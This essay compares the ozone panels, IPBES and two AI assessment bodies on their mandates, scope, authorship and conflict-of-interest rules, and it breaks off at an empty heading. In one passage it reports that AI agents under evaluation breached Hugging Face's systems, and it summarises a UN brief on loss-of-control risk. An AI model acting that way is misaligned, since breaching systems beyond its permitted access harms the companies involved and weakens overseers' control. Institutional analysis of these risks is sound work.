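# Designing international scientific assessments of AI: what the ozone and biodiversity panels show

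## What a scientific assessment is, and the four bodies compared

A scientific assessment is a structured judgement by experts of what existing research shows on questions that matter to policy. The experts who write one do no new research and make no rules. Governments ask for assessments when they have to act on a subject with many technical and partly conflicting studies. Each government might otherwise pick the studies that suit it. In 1955 the UN set up a committee to assess the effects of atomic radiation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the best known of these bodies, followed in 1988, and others now cover the ozone layer, biodiversity and, since 2023, artificial intelligence.

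AI has two international assessments. One is the International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report), an expert review that the UK government commissioned after a summit in 2023. The other comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel), whose 40 members published their first findings in July 2026. Both face two difficulties. The states that compete hardest over AI would have to believe the same document, and the research moves so fast that a finding may be out of date by the time it is published. The ozone and biodiversity bodies have had much longer to learn which arrangements keep working, although neither developed around a technology that changes from month to month.

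### Where assessment stops

The history of the ozone layer shows how research, assessment and regulation differ. Research in the 1970s and early 1980s detected chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, in the stratosphere, along with the form of chlorine that takes part in destroying ozone. By 1985 experts had weighed the accumulated results together. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) report *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol* (1999), they could not yet separate any loss caused by CFCs from the ozone layer's natural variation, but they predicted substantial losses in the coming decades if emissions kept growing. A judgement like this, which includes what cannot yet be shown, is an assessment. Regulation came in September 1987, when governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to freeze and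 later halve the production and consumption of CFCs. They considered the science, along with legal, economic and ethical questions that atmospheric chemists have no special standing to settle.

Policy advice goes further than assessment because an adviser recommends a course of action. The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which reports on substitutes, feasibility and cost, may not do this. Under its terms of reference, which UNEP reproduces in *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, TEAP "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy", and it does not judge national plans. In practice, the distinction is less sharp than this wording suggests. The same terms let TEAP offer technical recommendations when governments ask for them, and experts who report that a substitute works and costs little have already answered much of what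 a regulator has to consider, although governments still make the decision.

An inspector checks what one factory, company or state has done and whether it broke a rule. Inspectors usually need a right of entry and some penalty for refusal, whereas assessors work mainly from evidence that other people have already produced. The UN's radiation committee evaluates sources, exposures and risks, but it does not inspect or regulate, and it leaves safety standards to bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, credit this separation with preserving trust in the committee for nearly seven decades, amid geopolitical tension. The claim is plausible, and it matters for AI because rival states would again have to trust the same assessors. But a single committee is weak evidence,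 and this one also had steady funding from the UN's regular budget.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Governments may not use an assessment even if its science is good. Cash and colleagues (2003) argued in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* that scientific knowledge is more likely to affect action when the institutions producing it attend to credibility, relevance (which they call "salience") and legitimacy together. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on how scientists communicate about eruptions.

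Most of the same researchers had defined the terms a year earlier, in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002). They call information credible if the reader thinks it meets scientific and technical standards. They call it relevant if it bears on a choice the reader faces and arrives in time to affect that choice, and legitimate if the reader considers the process behind it unbiased and fair to the people whose interests and concerns are at stake.

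Their example of credible science without relevance is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the mid-1990s. Its intended readers were the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main treaty on the conservation of species and ecosystems. The assessors pursued questions that were of little interest to those governments, which largely ignored the result. The IPCC had a different problem in its early years. Its founders prioritized credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, and delegates from developing countries began to object that the process included too few of their scientists and too little of their perspective.

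On this account, each audience judges credibility for itself, so the same report can be credible in London and suspect in Beijing. Ministers can rarely check a claim about atmospheric chemistry or the behaviour of a language model, so they look at which experts took part, which organisation stands behind them, and whether outside interests seem to have influenced the result. Track record also matters, because readers learn over the years whether the experts were right, and the two AI bodies have had little time to build one.

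Measures that raise one quality often lower another. Involving officials early in the planning helps experts ask useful questions, but it can also make people suspect that politics shaped the answers. Scientists who work separately from officials avoid that suspicion but must guess what governments need to know. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls the balance a "fragile equilibrium" in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) and warns that institutions that lose it also lose their authority.

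Cash and colleagues also hold that an assessment fails if it falls below some minimum on any one of the three qualities. They do not say what the minimum is, and they expect it to vary by issue. Their 2002 cases come from water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, none of them a technology over which great powers compete. The three qualities are therefore useful for describing what a design choice gains and loses, but closer cases are needed to judge how much credibility an AI assessment should risk to keep a suspicious government involved.

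### The ozone panels and IPBES

The ozone panels exist because Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires them. The parties, meaning the states that have joined the protocol, must assess its control measures from 1990 and at least every four years after that, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they must convene panels of experts, who then have one year to report. The duty to assess thus falls on the governments, and the experts supply the material. The parties endorsed four panels at their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989, for science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The technology and economics panels merged in 1990 to form TEAP, leaving today's three panels.

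The three ozone panels differ considerably in size and structure. The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the state of the ozone layer and related atmospheric questions, including links with climate, and draws on hundreds of scientists around the world. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel, which covers how a thinner ozone layer harms health and ecosystems, had 25 members in 1999. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) has about 18 to 22 members and works through five committees of roughly 20 experts each, on matters such as foams, fire suppression and refrigeration. The committees include people from industry as well as officials and academics.

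Every four years, according to UNEP's *Assessment Panel Overview*, a synthesis report combines the key findings of all three panels. The parties also put questions to the panels between these assessments, and TEAP in particular responds with yearly updates and reports on single topics. UNEP lists 60 assessment reports from 1988 to 1999, far more than a four-year cycle alone would produce. The experts finish their own texts before the parties make decisions at the yearly Meeting of the Parties.

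The biodiversity body is the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). Governments founded it in Panama City in April 2012, after seven years of consultations. The consultations began as a follow-up to the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a single large survey of the world's ecosystems that ran from 2001 to 2005. IPBES had 153 member states in February 2026, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) in *12th Session of the IPBES Plenary and Stakeholder Day* (2026), although the United States had announced that it intended to withdraw.

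The Plenary, made up of representatives of the member states, governs the platform and commissions its assessments. A Bureau oversees the administration. The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, 25 scientists elected by the Plenary, is responsible for the scientific side, and a wider team of experts works on each assessment. These teams draw on the knowledge of Indigenous peoples and local communities as well as published science, which makes the work more inclusive but also, as Velasco and colleagues point out, more complex.

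IPBES has no fixed interval between assessments, unlike the Montreal Protocol, which has one every four years. The IPBES Plenary adopts a work programme and adds to it over time. The first assessments, including one on pollinators, came out in 2016, the first global assessment in May 2019, and an assessment of business and biodiversity in February 2026. The second global assessment is expected in 2028, nine years after the first. When the authors have finished an assessment, governments approve the summary for policymakers, the short text that most officials will read. They also accept the underlying chapters, an endorsement that does not cover their wording.

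### The two AI bodies

The AI Safety Report began with the AI safety summit the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there wanted a shared base of evidence on general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task, such as the large ones behind chatbots and agents). The UK commissioned the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio to chair the work. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024).

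Two shorter "key updates" came later that year. The first covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the blog intltechventures (2025) dates it to 15 October. On 25 November, the Australian Department of Industry published the other, *Second key update* (2025), which covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, as the chair's team announced in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). No further edition or update seems to have followed by early December 2026.

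More than 100 experts contributed to that second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and over 30 of them formed the writing team. An Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the UN, comments on drafts. The 2026 list includes China but not the United States. The panel's role is only advisory, as the writers had full discretion over the content and the Chair has ultimate responsibility for it. The secretariat is split between the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The team also narrowed the second edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the UN's new panel.

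The UN AI Panel has a wider remit and a more formal parent body. Governments committed to creating it in the Global Digital Compact, adopted at a UN summit in 2024 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI). The General Assembly established it by resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025 and voted in February 2026 to appoint its members, whose terms run until February 2029 (Minkara 2026). Members serve in a personal capacity and cover the opportunities of AI as well as its risks, but not its military uses. Rival powers would be least willing to share evidence about military uses, though they may also need it most there.

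The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, in time for a UN meeting of governments in Geneva the following week. The report covers seven domains, including the trajectory of AI science, the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, and its regular reports are to be annual.

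The panel has since added a faster kind of publication, the thematic brief. The first, released on 21 September 2026, is about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the accompanying announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concludes that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people can reliably control more capable ones. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

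A brief about one breach at named companies comes close to an accident investigation. The panel kept it an assessment by relating the incident to wider research on agents that pursue unintended goals, and by separating what the incident shows from what might happen later. UN staff coordinate the panel's secretariat but do not direct its scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

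Bengio co-chairs the UN AI Panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, and chaired both editions of the AI Safety Report. The overlap should help the two bodies divide the work sensibly. It also means their opinions are not fully independent, so a sceptical government has less reason to be persuaded when they agree.

IPBES is the only one of the four bodies where governments must agree on the wording that most officials will read. At the other three, the experts finish the text themselves.

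| Body | Founder | Who commissions the work | Size | Cycle | Last word on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone panels | Parties to the Montreal Protocol, under Article 6; panels endorsed in 1989 | The parties | Hundreds of scientists (science); 25 members in 1999 (environmental effects); about 18–22 members plus five committees of about 20 (TEAP) | At least every four years; yearly updates from TEAP | The panels' experts |
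| IPBES | Governments meeting in Panama City, 2012 | The Plenary | 153 member states; 25 scientists on the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel; a separate team for each assessment | No fixed interval; global assessments in 2019 and, as planned, 2028 | The Plenary for the summary; the authors for the chapters, which the Plenary accepts |
| AI Safety Report | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | The UK government | Over 100 experts, including a writing team of over 30; advisers from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | About yearly so far, with two key updates in late 2025 | The writing team and the Chair |
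| UN AI Panel | UN General Assembly, 2025 | The General Assembly | 40 members | Yearly reports, with thematic briefs in between | The panel's members |

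## Who sets the questions, and how broad they should be

Before experts can write an assessment, someone has to decide what subject it will cover, which questions it will answer and which judgements it may not make. The subject might be the ozone layer, and one question might be whether emissions of a controlled chemical match the amounts that countries report. The assessment might not be allowed to judge whether one country's phase-out plan is any good. A body with a narrow subject can still face a wide range of questions, and governments may control one of these decisions while experts control another.

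### The ozone panels work from a list

In 1989 the parties to the Montreal Protocol specified the questions down to the chapter headings. Their terms of reference, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, list 26 chapters for the four panels of the time. The science panel's four chapters were an introduction, polar ozone, global trends and model prediction. The terms called for 50 to 100 pages for each of these chapters, plus a ten-page executive summary in language policymakers could use. The technical panel's chapters followed the industries that used the chemicals, such as refrigeration, foams and solvents. One of the nine economic chapters covered how financing and technology transfer would change the cost of giving up CFCs, a question of interest to developing countries.

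Under the terms, only a working group of the parties was to make recommendations, after merging the four reports, and it would advise on the control measures. The parties could plan in such detail because they already had a treaty to revise and a date for revising it. Governments that want an assessment of AI have no comparable treaty, so they would have to agree on the questions without a list of control measures to start from.

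A fixed list of chapters becomes outdated, and the parties now agree on a new list of "areas of focus" for each four-yearly round. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's page on *Decision I/3* records such decisions for the reports of 2014, 2018, 2022 and 2026. For 2022, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's text of *Decision XXXI/2* gave the science panel eight items and TEAP five. The lists are longer for the reports due by 31 December 2026, with ten items for the science panel and eleven for TEAP in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's text of *Decision XXXV/3*. The science panel must now also estimate how much warming the protocol has avoided, and report on how rockets, satellites and wildfires may affect the ozone layer.

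Governments bargain over these lists. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat (2023) posted three versions of the 2026 list between 4 and 7 July 2023, along with a paper listing extra topics and an EU comparison with the previous decision. The experts then had about three and a half years until their deadline. A list of AI questions agreed in July 2023 would have predated the capable AI agents that now cause some of the most urgent worries.

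The ozone parties have a partial remedy for this. Both decisions ask the panels to report any significant development they think deserves notice, and the 2026 list for the science panel ends with an item covering anything else relevant to the ozone treaties. The experts can therefore raise issues the parties didn't ask about. Experts assessing AI would need to do this far more often than ozone experts do.

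The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* bar TEAP from judging the merit or success of national plans, strategies or regulations. TEAP therefore may not report that a country's plan has failed, even if the evidence is clear. The parties have not always been this strict. In 1989, one of the economics panel's chapters was an economic evaluation of policy scenarios.

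The parties' own questions also come close to asking for what the ban forbids. For 2026, they have asked TEAP how changes in regulations on a group of very persistent chemicals could affect the choice of substitutes. TEAP can answer by describing consequences, such as which refrigerants a restriction would take off the market, without saying whether the restriction is wise.

The science panel's work comes even closer to examining what countries do. The panel must compare emissions inferred from atmospheric measurements with estimates based on reported data, and explain any discrepancy. A large gap suggests that someone's figures are wrong or incomplete. Rival powers might accept an AI assessment on similar terms if experts reported how often a type of safeguard fails and left governments to argue about whose regulations are to blame.

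### From request to outline at IPBES

No treaty tells IPBES what to assess next, so each assessment begins with a request. The IPBES procedures for preparing reports then set out a sequence:

1. Governments and other organisations send requests to the secretariat.
2. The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel and the Bureau rank the requests. They analyse each one's scientific and policy relevance and what it would mean for the budget. No proposal may reach the Plenary without at least an initial scoping, which checks whether the work is feasible.
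3. The Plenary decides which topics should go forward to a full scoping.
4. The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel chooses experts for a scoping workshop from names that governments and scientific organisations have put forward. The organisations' nominees may fill at most a fifth of the places. The experts propose chapters, policy questions, methods, geographical limits, a timetable and a cost, and they list known gaps in knowledge that would hinder the work.
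5. The Plenary reviews the result and decides whether the assessment should go ahead. For an assessment of a single theme, it can delegate this decision in advance, within an agreed budget and timetable. Member governments then have four weeks to comment on the scoping report.

In IPBES, experts draft the questions and governments choose among them, whereas the parties to the ozone treaty write the list themselves. Either arrangement makes an assessment less likely to be ignored by its intended readers, as the Global Biodiversity Assessment largely was. The IPBES process also makes experts consider early on whether the evidence can support an answer, which diplomats drafting a list at a meeting may not do.

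Requiring Plenary approval of the scope delays the start of a global IPBES assessment. One Plenary session must approve the full scoping and another must approve its result, and the Plenary meets roughly once a year. Author selection comes only after that. IPBES can use a lighter scoping process for urgent topics, but the Plenary must still agree before the authors start. Even with an agreed outline, governments may negotiate for a long time at the end, as they did over the "nexus" assessment, which linked biodiversity, water, food and health.

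### A dispute over the framework itself

Governments can agree on a topic and its chapters while experts disagree about the concepts that should organise them. This happened at IPBES with "ecosystem services", a phrase in its own name that refers to the benefits people get from nature, such as pollination, timber or clean water. IPBES now assesses these benefits as part of "nature's contributions to people".

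According to the IPBES guide for authors, the newer concept of "nature's contributions to people" includes ecosystem services and the notion of "nature's gifts" from Indigenous and local knowledge. A contribution can be harmful or beneficial, depending on the culture. Authors may report under 18 general categories, which allow comparison between places, or describe one place in terms that its own people would use.

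Díaz, Pascual and colleagues (2018) defended the change in *Assessing nature's contributions to people*, published in *Science*. They argued that natural science and economics had dominated work on ecosystem services, and that the new concept gave culture and other kinds of knowledge a more central place. Many ecosystem services researchers disagreed with this description of their field. De Groot and colleagues (2018) titled their reply *Ecosystem Services are Nature's Contributions to People*. Peterson and colleagues (2018), in *Welcoming different perspectives in IPBES*, saw room for both concepts.

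The critics had a fair point that if the new concept contains the old one, much of the existing research carries over unchanged, and a second vocabulary makes findings harder to compare with earlier ones. But the choice of concept also affects whose evidence fits in an assessment. A community's account of a sacred forest is awkward to enter in a table of services, and easier to include as a contribution whose meaning depends on culture. More data could not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what the data should describe.

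The word "safety" raises a similar difficulty for AI. Someone assessing AI safety will naturally look for accidents, misuse and loss of control. A health minister in a poor country may think the greater harm is that useful systems do not work in patients' languages. Whether this counts as a safety problem depends on the assessment's framework, and governments will notice who chose it.

### What the two AI bodies may cover

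The AI Safety Report has a narrow subject, which became narrower in 2026. Its *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) covered only general-purpose AI at least as capable as the leading models at the time. The UK government's first full edition kept that limit, on the grounds that general-purpose AI had advanced fastest and researchers understood its risks less well. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that this limit excludes systems such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already have large effects on societies.

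In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cover malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects on jobs and human autonomy. They justify the narrower focus by what they call the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may choose ineffective measures if they act early and may act too late if they wait for proof. They concentrate on the frontier because scientific understanding is weakest there, which makes the dilemma worst. The chair says that extensive consultation preceded the change, but no body of governments had to approve the new scope, whereas at IPBES the Plenary would have to.

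The UN AI Panel's subject is much broader. Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for assessments of research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI but does not give the panel a list of questions. It also lists seven themes, including human rights, open-source software and gaps in capacity, for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly meeting of governments where the panel presents its report. The panel may cover those themes, but the resolution does not require it to.

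This leaves the panel freer than the ozone panels or the experts who write IPBES reports. It can issue thematic briefs whenever it thinks they are necessary. In July 2026, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) named possible subjects for briefs, including the environment, child safety and financial markets. The first brief, in September, was instead about that summer's Hugging Face breach. A body that needed governments to approve the scope first could hardly have responded so quickly. But the panel may misjudge what governments need, although its co-chairs hear from the General Assembly up to twice a year and the panel has offered to take on tasks that states set.

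Both AI bodies are also less restricted than TEAP in the judgements they may make. The resolution calls for a UN panel report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. Experts can still evaluate policies under both approaches, and the UN panel lists the effectiveness of governance instruments as a possible brief.

In practice both have come close to prescribing policy. Bengio and colleagues write that developers should evaluate the risks of open-weight models before releasing them. The UN panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists. Both proposals are mild, but a government that distrusts the UN could object that a UN panel sees merit in a larger role for the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" at the report's launch,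 according to UN News in *'The science is here'*. He may give that advice as a politician, but the panel has no authority to do so under its mandate.

### The case for a narrow scope

One argument for keeping an assessment narrow is that fewer topics should mean fewer disputes, since each topic brings in governments and companies with something to lose from what the text says. Each topic also needs its own authors, literature and reviewers, so a shorter list should make the work faster, which matters more in AI than in most fields. Finally, if the most capable systems pose the gravest dangers that states share, a report confined to those systems still covers what states most need to agree on.

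The claim about disputes is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Pouget and colleagues warn that a wider scope creates more openings for disagreement that could derail the process, but they base this on the judgement of an expert workshop, not on a count of disputes. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success partly to its clearly defined scope. However, the Protocol is a treaty, and the panels that serve it have always answered a wide range of questions, from damage to human health to the cost of replacing solvents. The lists of questions have become longer in recent rounds, and the parties have still agreed on them.

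A broad scope evidently does not prevent a quick report. The UN panel published a report on seven domains within five months of its members' appointment. The AI Safety Report, which has a narrower subject, took about six months to reach an interim version and over a year to reach its first full edition.

But the UN panel gave up depth to move quickly. Excluding references, its preliminary report covers seven domains in 46 pages, while the 2026 AI Safety Report has nearly 150. The panel could also build on the AI Safety Report, which it cites, and Bengio helped to lead both. A broad assessment may be able to move quickly only if someone else has already done the detailed work on the hardest topics.

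Comparing the AI bodies with the slower ones is also misleading, because the slower bodies have broad subjects and also need government approval. The IPCC covers a wide subject and typically takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues, but representatives of 195 states also approve its summaries line by line. Neither AI body has that step, and its absence may explain more of their speed than the number of topics does.

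### Whose priorities a risk report serves

Other governments are most likely to reject the remaining premise, that the dangers of the most capable systems are what states most need to agree on. This is a view about priorities, and states' priorities differ partly because their positions do. The UN panel cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. For most other countries, the most capable models are built abroad. Their governments may worry more about access, cost and dependence than about losing control of a system they could not have trained themselves.

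Pouget and colleagues argue that a report limited to the risks of advanced AI can look like a decision to put those risks first. It may frustrate countries that fear missing the economic benefits, and the paper includes China and France among them as well as low-income states. Without such countries, the findings may not lead to much joint action.

Signs of this discomfort have appeared around the AI Safety Report itself, including a dissent from Ireland's representative over its tone. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, linked safety to inclusion, open models, and fair access to computing power and data.

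The objection does not show that a risk report's findings are wrong, just as omitting the convenience of driving does not make a study of car crashes biased. But the report can still lose legitimacy, because legitimacy depends on the process, which includes the choice of subject. Pouget and colleagues expect that a broader report might also meet opposition, from Britain and the United States, which might see it as diluting the discussion of risk, so they propose two separate reports.

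Another option could be to keep the subject narrow but examine a wider range of questions about it, as the ozone panels did. In 1989 they dealt with a small group of chemicals, but they still had to examine who would pay to replace them and how technology transfer would affect the cost. Developing countries could therefore find their own concerns among the chapters. An AI assessment could likewise cover only the most capable general-purpose models and examine what dangers they pose, who can use them, what safeguards cost, and which countries lack the staff to test them. This would raise more disputes than a list of risks alone, but far fewer than an assessment of all of AI's effects on society.

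### Military AI

Military AI is the clearest case of a subject that governments chose to leave out. An early draft of the UN panel's *Terms of Reference* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Global Digital Compact. The draft of 24 June 2025 limited the resolution itself to that domain. By 17 July, the text also applied the limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the final resolution kept that wording. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The narrower scope probably made that easier, although the drafts do not record any delegation's reasons.

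The limit appears in the resolution's preamble, outside the numbered paragraphs that define the panel's tasks, but the panel treats it as binding. The panel has also concluded that malicious use of chemical and biological technologies falls outside its mandate where it concerns the military. It does list misuse of these technologies by non-state actors among the gaps in current evidence, so it can ask whether AI would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether AI would help a state's weapons programme do so. Much of the evidence, such as tests of what a model knows about dangerous biology, would be the same for both questions.

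The AI Safety Report's 2024 and 2025 texts also excluded military applications such as autonomous weapons, on the grounds that other forums cover them. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes more than a decade of intergovernmental talks on autonomous weapons and a newer series of summits on military AI. These talks and summits are for negotiation and do not provide the missing assessment. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* excludes civilian AI.

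A boundary based on purpose works better for missiles than for general-purpose AI models, because a hospital and an army can use the same model. SIPRI (2025) found that advances in civilian AI affect international security in several ways, including through cyberattacks and weapons development.

Experts could respect the exclusion and still provide useful evidence by assessing what models can do rather than how armed forces use them. Bengio and colleagues already do this in part. They report that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, which matters to defence ministries even if the text does not mention them.

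### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are harder to assess in a report that covers only risks, because a government deciding whether to restrict their release has to compare the dangers with the benefits. Bengio and colleagues depart from their focus on risks here to describe how such models help researchers, small companies and speakers of neglected languages. They also explain that users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further, and that developers cannot recall a model after releasing it.

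The UN panel agrees on these central facts but weighs them differently. Its one-page box begins with benefits, such as crop-yield prediction and medical imaging in the global South, and names models from China, Europe, the United Arab Emirates and Russia before turning to the difficulty of control. Bengio and colleagues spend about six pages on the subject. They discuss "marginal risk", meaning how much a release adds to the danger from existing models and technologies, and warn that many small increases can add up to a large one. A regulator would probably find that analysis more useful, but the UN panel's box shows more clearly why many countries would resist restrictions.

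Even the vocabulary differs. Bengio and colleagues separate open-weight models from open-source ones because most developers who publish weights don't release their training code and data. The UN panel puts both under the heading "open-source artificial intelligence", which could lead a reader to think that outsiders can inspect far more of these systems than they can.

The rival powers also have unequal stakes in the answer. By the time of the 2026 AI Safety Report, Chinese developers had become particularly important providers of open-weight models, while several leading American companies kept their best models closed. A finding that open release is too dangerous would therefore hurt Chinese companies more. SIPRI adds that releasing highly capable models openly could change how countries compete in military technology. The UN panel is not allowed to study that possibility, and the AI Safety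 Report's chapter on open-weight models covers malicious users but not competition between armed forces.

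## Who writes, who chooses them, and which interests disqualify

Putting experts on an assessment involves nominating candidates, selecting among them, and formally appointing those selected. The ozone, biodiversity and AI bodies divide these three powers between governments and experts very differently, and a suspicious government can learn a good deal from the division before it reads the findings.

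### How the ozone panels find their members

In 1989 the parties to the Montreal Protocol left the choice of atmospheric scientists largely to their peers. Under the terms of reference published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, a committee of the Scientific Assessment Panel's chairs selects the experts, convenes the meetings and prepares the executive summary. The experts must have an international reputation in the field, and the panel must have the widest possible geographical balance. The terms give governments no vote on individual authors. Chairs may pick people they already know, but they can also directly invite the specialists they need, such as an expert in polar ozone.

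Governments kept much more control over TEAP, whose findings on substitutes can make or lose money for particular companies. Only a party can nominate a TEAP member, and it does so through its national focal point, the office that handles the country's business under the treaty. If TEAP's co-chairs find a candidate, the focal point still has to agree. The Meeting of the Parties then appoints members for terms of up to four years. It can reappoint them for further terms, but only if their own government nominates them again.

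The parties have less control over who joins TEAP's committees. The co-chairs of each committee appoint its members in consultation with TEAP. TEAP and committee co-chairs can suggest names, but they must consult the candidate's government. The parties appoint about 20 people, and some of them appoint about 100 more. TEAP can also set up temporary groups to answer a single question, usually for no more than a year. An AI panel would probably need such groups often, because they would let it bring in specialists on a new problem without waiting for governments to meet.

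The parties aim for about half the members of TEAP and its committees to come from developing countries. A committee that misses this goal can still operate.

To help governments choose nominees, TEAP and its committees publish a matrix of expertise that lists their current experts, with names and affiliations, and the kinds of expertise they still need. TEAP must update it at least once a year. The parties have also told the UNEP Ozone Secretariat to post completed nomination forms on its meeting portals, so every party can compare a candidate with the expertise needed. A government can still nominate someone for political reasons, but the others will see that the panel had asked for, for example, a specialist in fire suppression. An AI panel could copy this with little effort, though it might have to update the matrix more than once a year.

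TEAP members serve as individuals. They may not currently represent a party to the protocol or take instructions from any government, company or campaign group, including whoever nominated them. But a member who wants another term needs the nominating government's support again, which gives that government some influence even if it never gives instructions.

### How IPBES selects from its lists

At IPBES, governments supply most of the names and scientists choose among them. The chair of IPBES issues a call that describes the disciplines an assessment needs. Candidates submit a CV and a conflict-of-interest form, and the government or organisation behind them confirms the nomination. The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel then selects four kinds of expert:

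- Co-chairs oversee the whole assessment.
- Coordinating lead authors each take charge of a chapter, usually with one or more colleagues.
- Lead authors write its sections.
- Review editors check that the authors have dealt properly with reviewers' comments.

When choosing authors, the panel has to consider the balance of scientific disciplines, regions, genders, views and systems of knowledge. It then tells the Plenary whom it chose and how far it achieved that balance. A government can object to an author at that point, but it cannot vote on individual names.

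IPBES applies the same 20% cap on organisations' nominees here as it does at scoping workshops. The cap depends on who nominates an expert, not on who employs them. A professor nominated by her own university therefore counts towards the cap, while a company scientist nominated by a government does not.

The cap also seems to allow some leeway. IPBES's *Pollination assessment experts* lists 63 co-chairs and authors for the platform's first assessment of pollinators, of whom organisations nominated 15, or 24%. National research institutes in Indonesia and South Africa nominated five of the 15, so not all the nominating organisations were independent of governments. The original selection could still have met the cap, because the rule also counts review editors and the list may include people who joined later.

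Experts can join an assessment in two other ways. If a team lacks people from a region or discipline, its co-chairs and coordinating lead authors can find someone, who is then nominated retroactively. Lead authors can also enlist contributing authors, who supply text, graphs or data for part of a chapter. According to the IPBES guide for authors, contributing authors need no nomination and do not normally fill in a conflict-of-interest form. This makes specialist help easy to get, but a company's scientist could supply material without the checks that a lead author faces.

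### TEAP's rules on conflicts of interest

Many of the people who know whether a new refrigerant works are employees of firms that make or use it. TEAP's rules therefore allow members to have commercial interests and try to limit the effects. In the terms published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, a conflict of interest is a current interest of a member, or of the member's partner or dependant, that a reasonable person would think does either of the following, or appears to:

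- It significantly impairs the member's objectivity.
- It creates an unfair advantage for a person or organisation.

A strong opinion does not create a conflict of interest. Under the rules, TEAP is expected to include people with different views and affiliations, balanced as far as possible. Expired interests that can no longer affect the work don't count, and neither do purely speculative ones. A member who has applied for a post at a chemical company and is waiting for the answer has an interest that counts, for example, while one who might apply there some day does not.

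Members must disclose potential conflicts every year and report any material change within 30 days. They must disclose who pays for their participation and other interests such as patents, shares, paid or unpaid positions, research grants, and advice to a government on how to implement the protocol. Shares held through a general mutual fund are exempt.

A member may withhold information about an interest on grounds of national security, a court case, future intellectual property rights, or commercial, government or industrial confidentiality. The member must declare that they are withholding something, and TEAP must exclude them completely from discussions and decisions on related topics. For instance, an engineer who would not reveal a confidential consultancy on insulating foams could not take part in TEAP's work on foams. The rule covers members' interests rather than technical data, so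 an engineer who disclosed the consultancy but kept a client's formula secret would not automatically be excluded.

If someone questions a member's interests, the member and the co-chairs first try to settle the matter through discussion. They can consult an advisory body of the co-chairs of the parties' working group and the president of the Bureau of the Meeting of the Parties. TEAP can also request an outside mediator. If these steps fail, TEAP can vote on recusal, which bars a member from a defined area of work. Recusing a TEAP member requires a three-quarters majority, and the member concerned does not vote. For ordinary committee members, the committee's co-chairs decide, but if the member appeals, recusal requires the support of three quarters of TEAP.

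On a panel of 20, the other 19 members would vote and recusal would need 15 votes, so five colleagues could block it. Oddly, TEAP can dismiss a member with fewer votes, since dismissal takes a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes if all 20 take part. A dismissed member can appeal to the next Meeting of the Parties. The high threshold for recusal protects experts from rivals who want to silence them, but it may also protect a member with a real conflict if enough colleagues are friends or have similar interests.

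Recusal can be partial. TEAP may bar a member from decisions on a topic but let them join the discussion, or bar them from both. Even a fully recused member may answer questions if the panel asks.

### The pesticide company authors at IPBES

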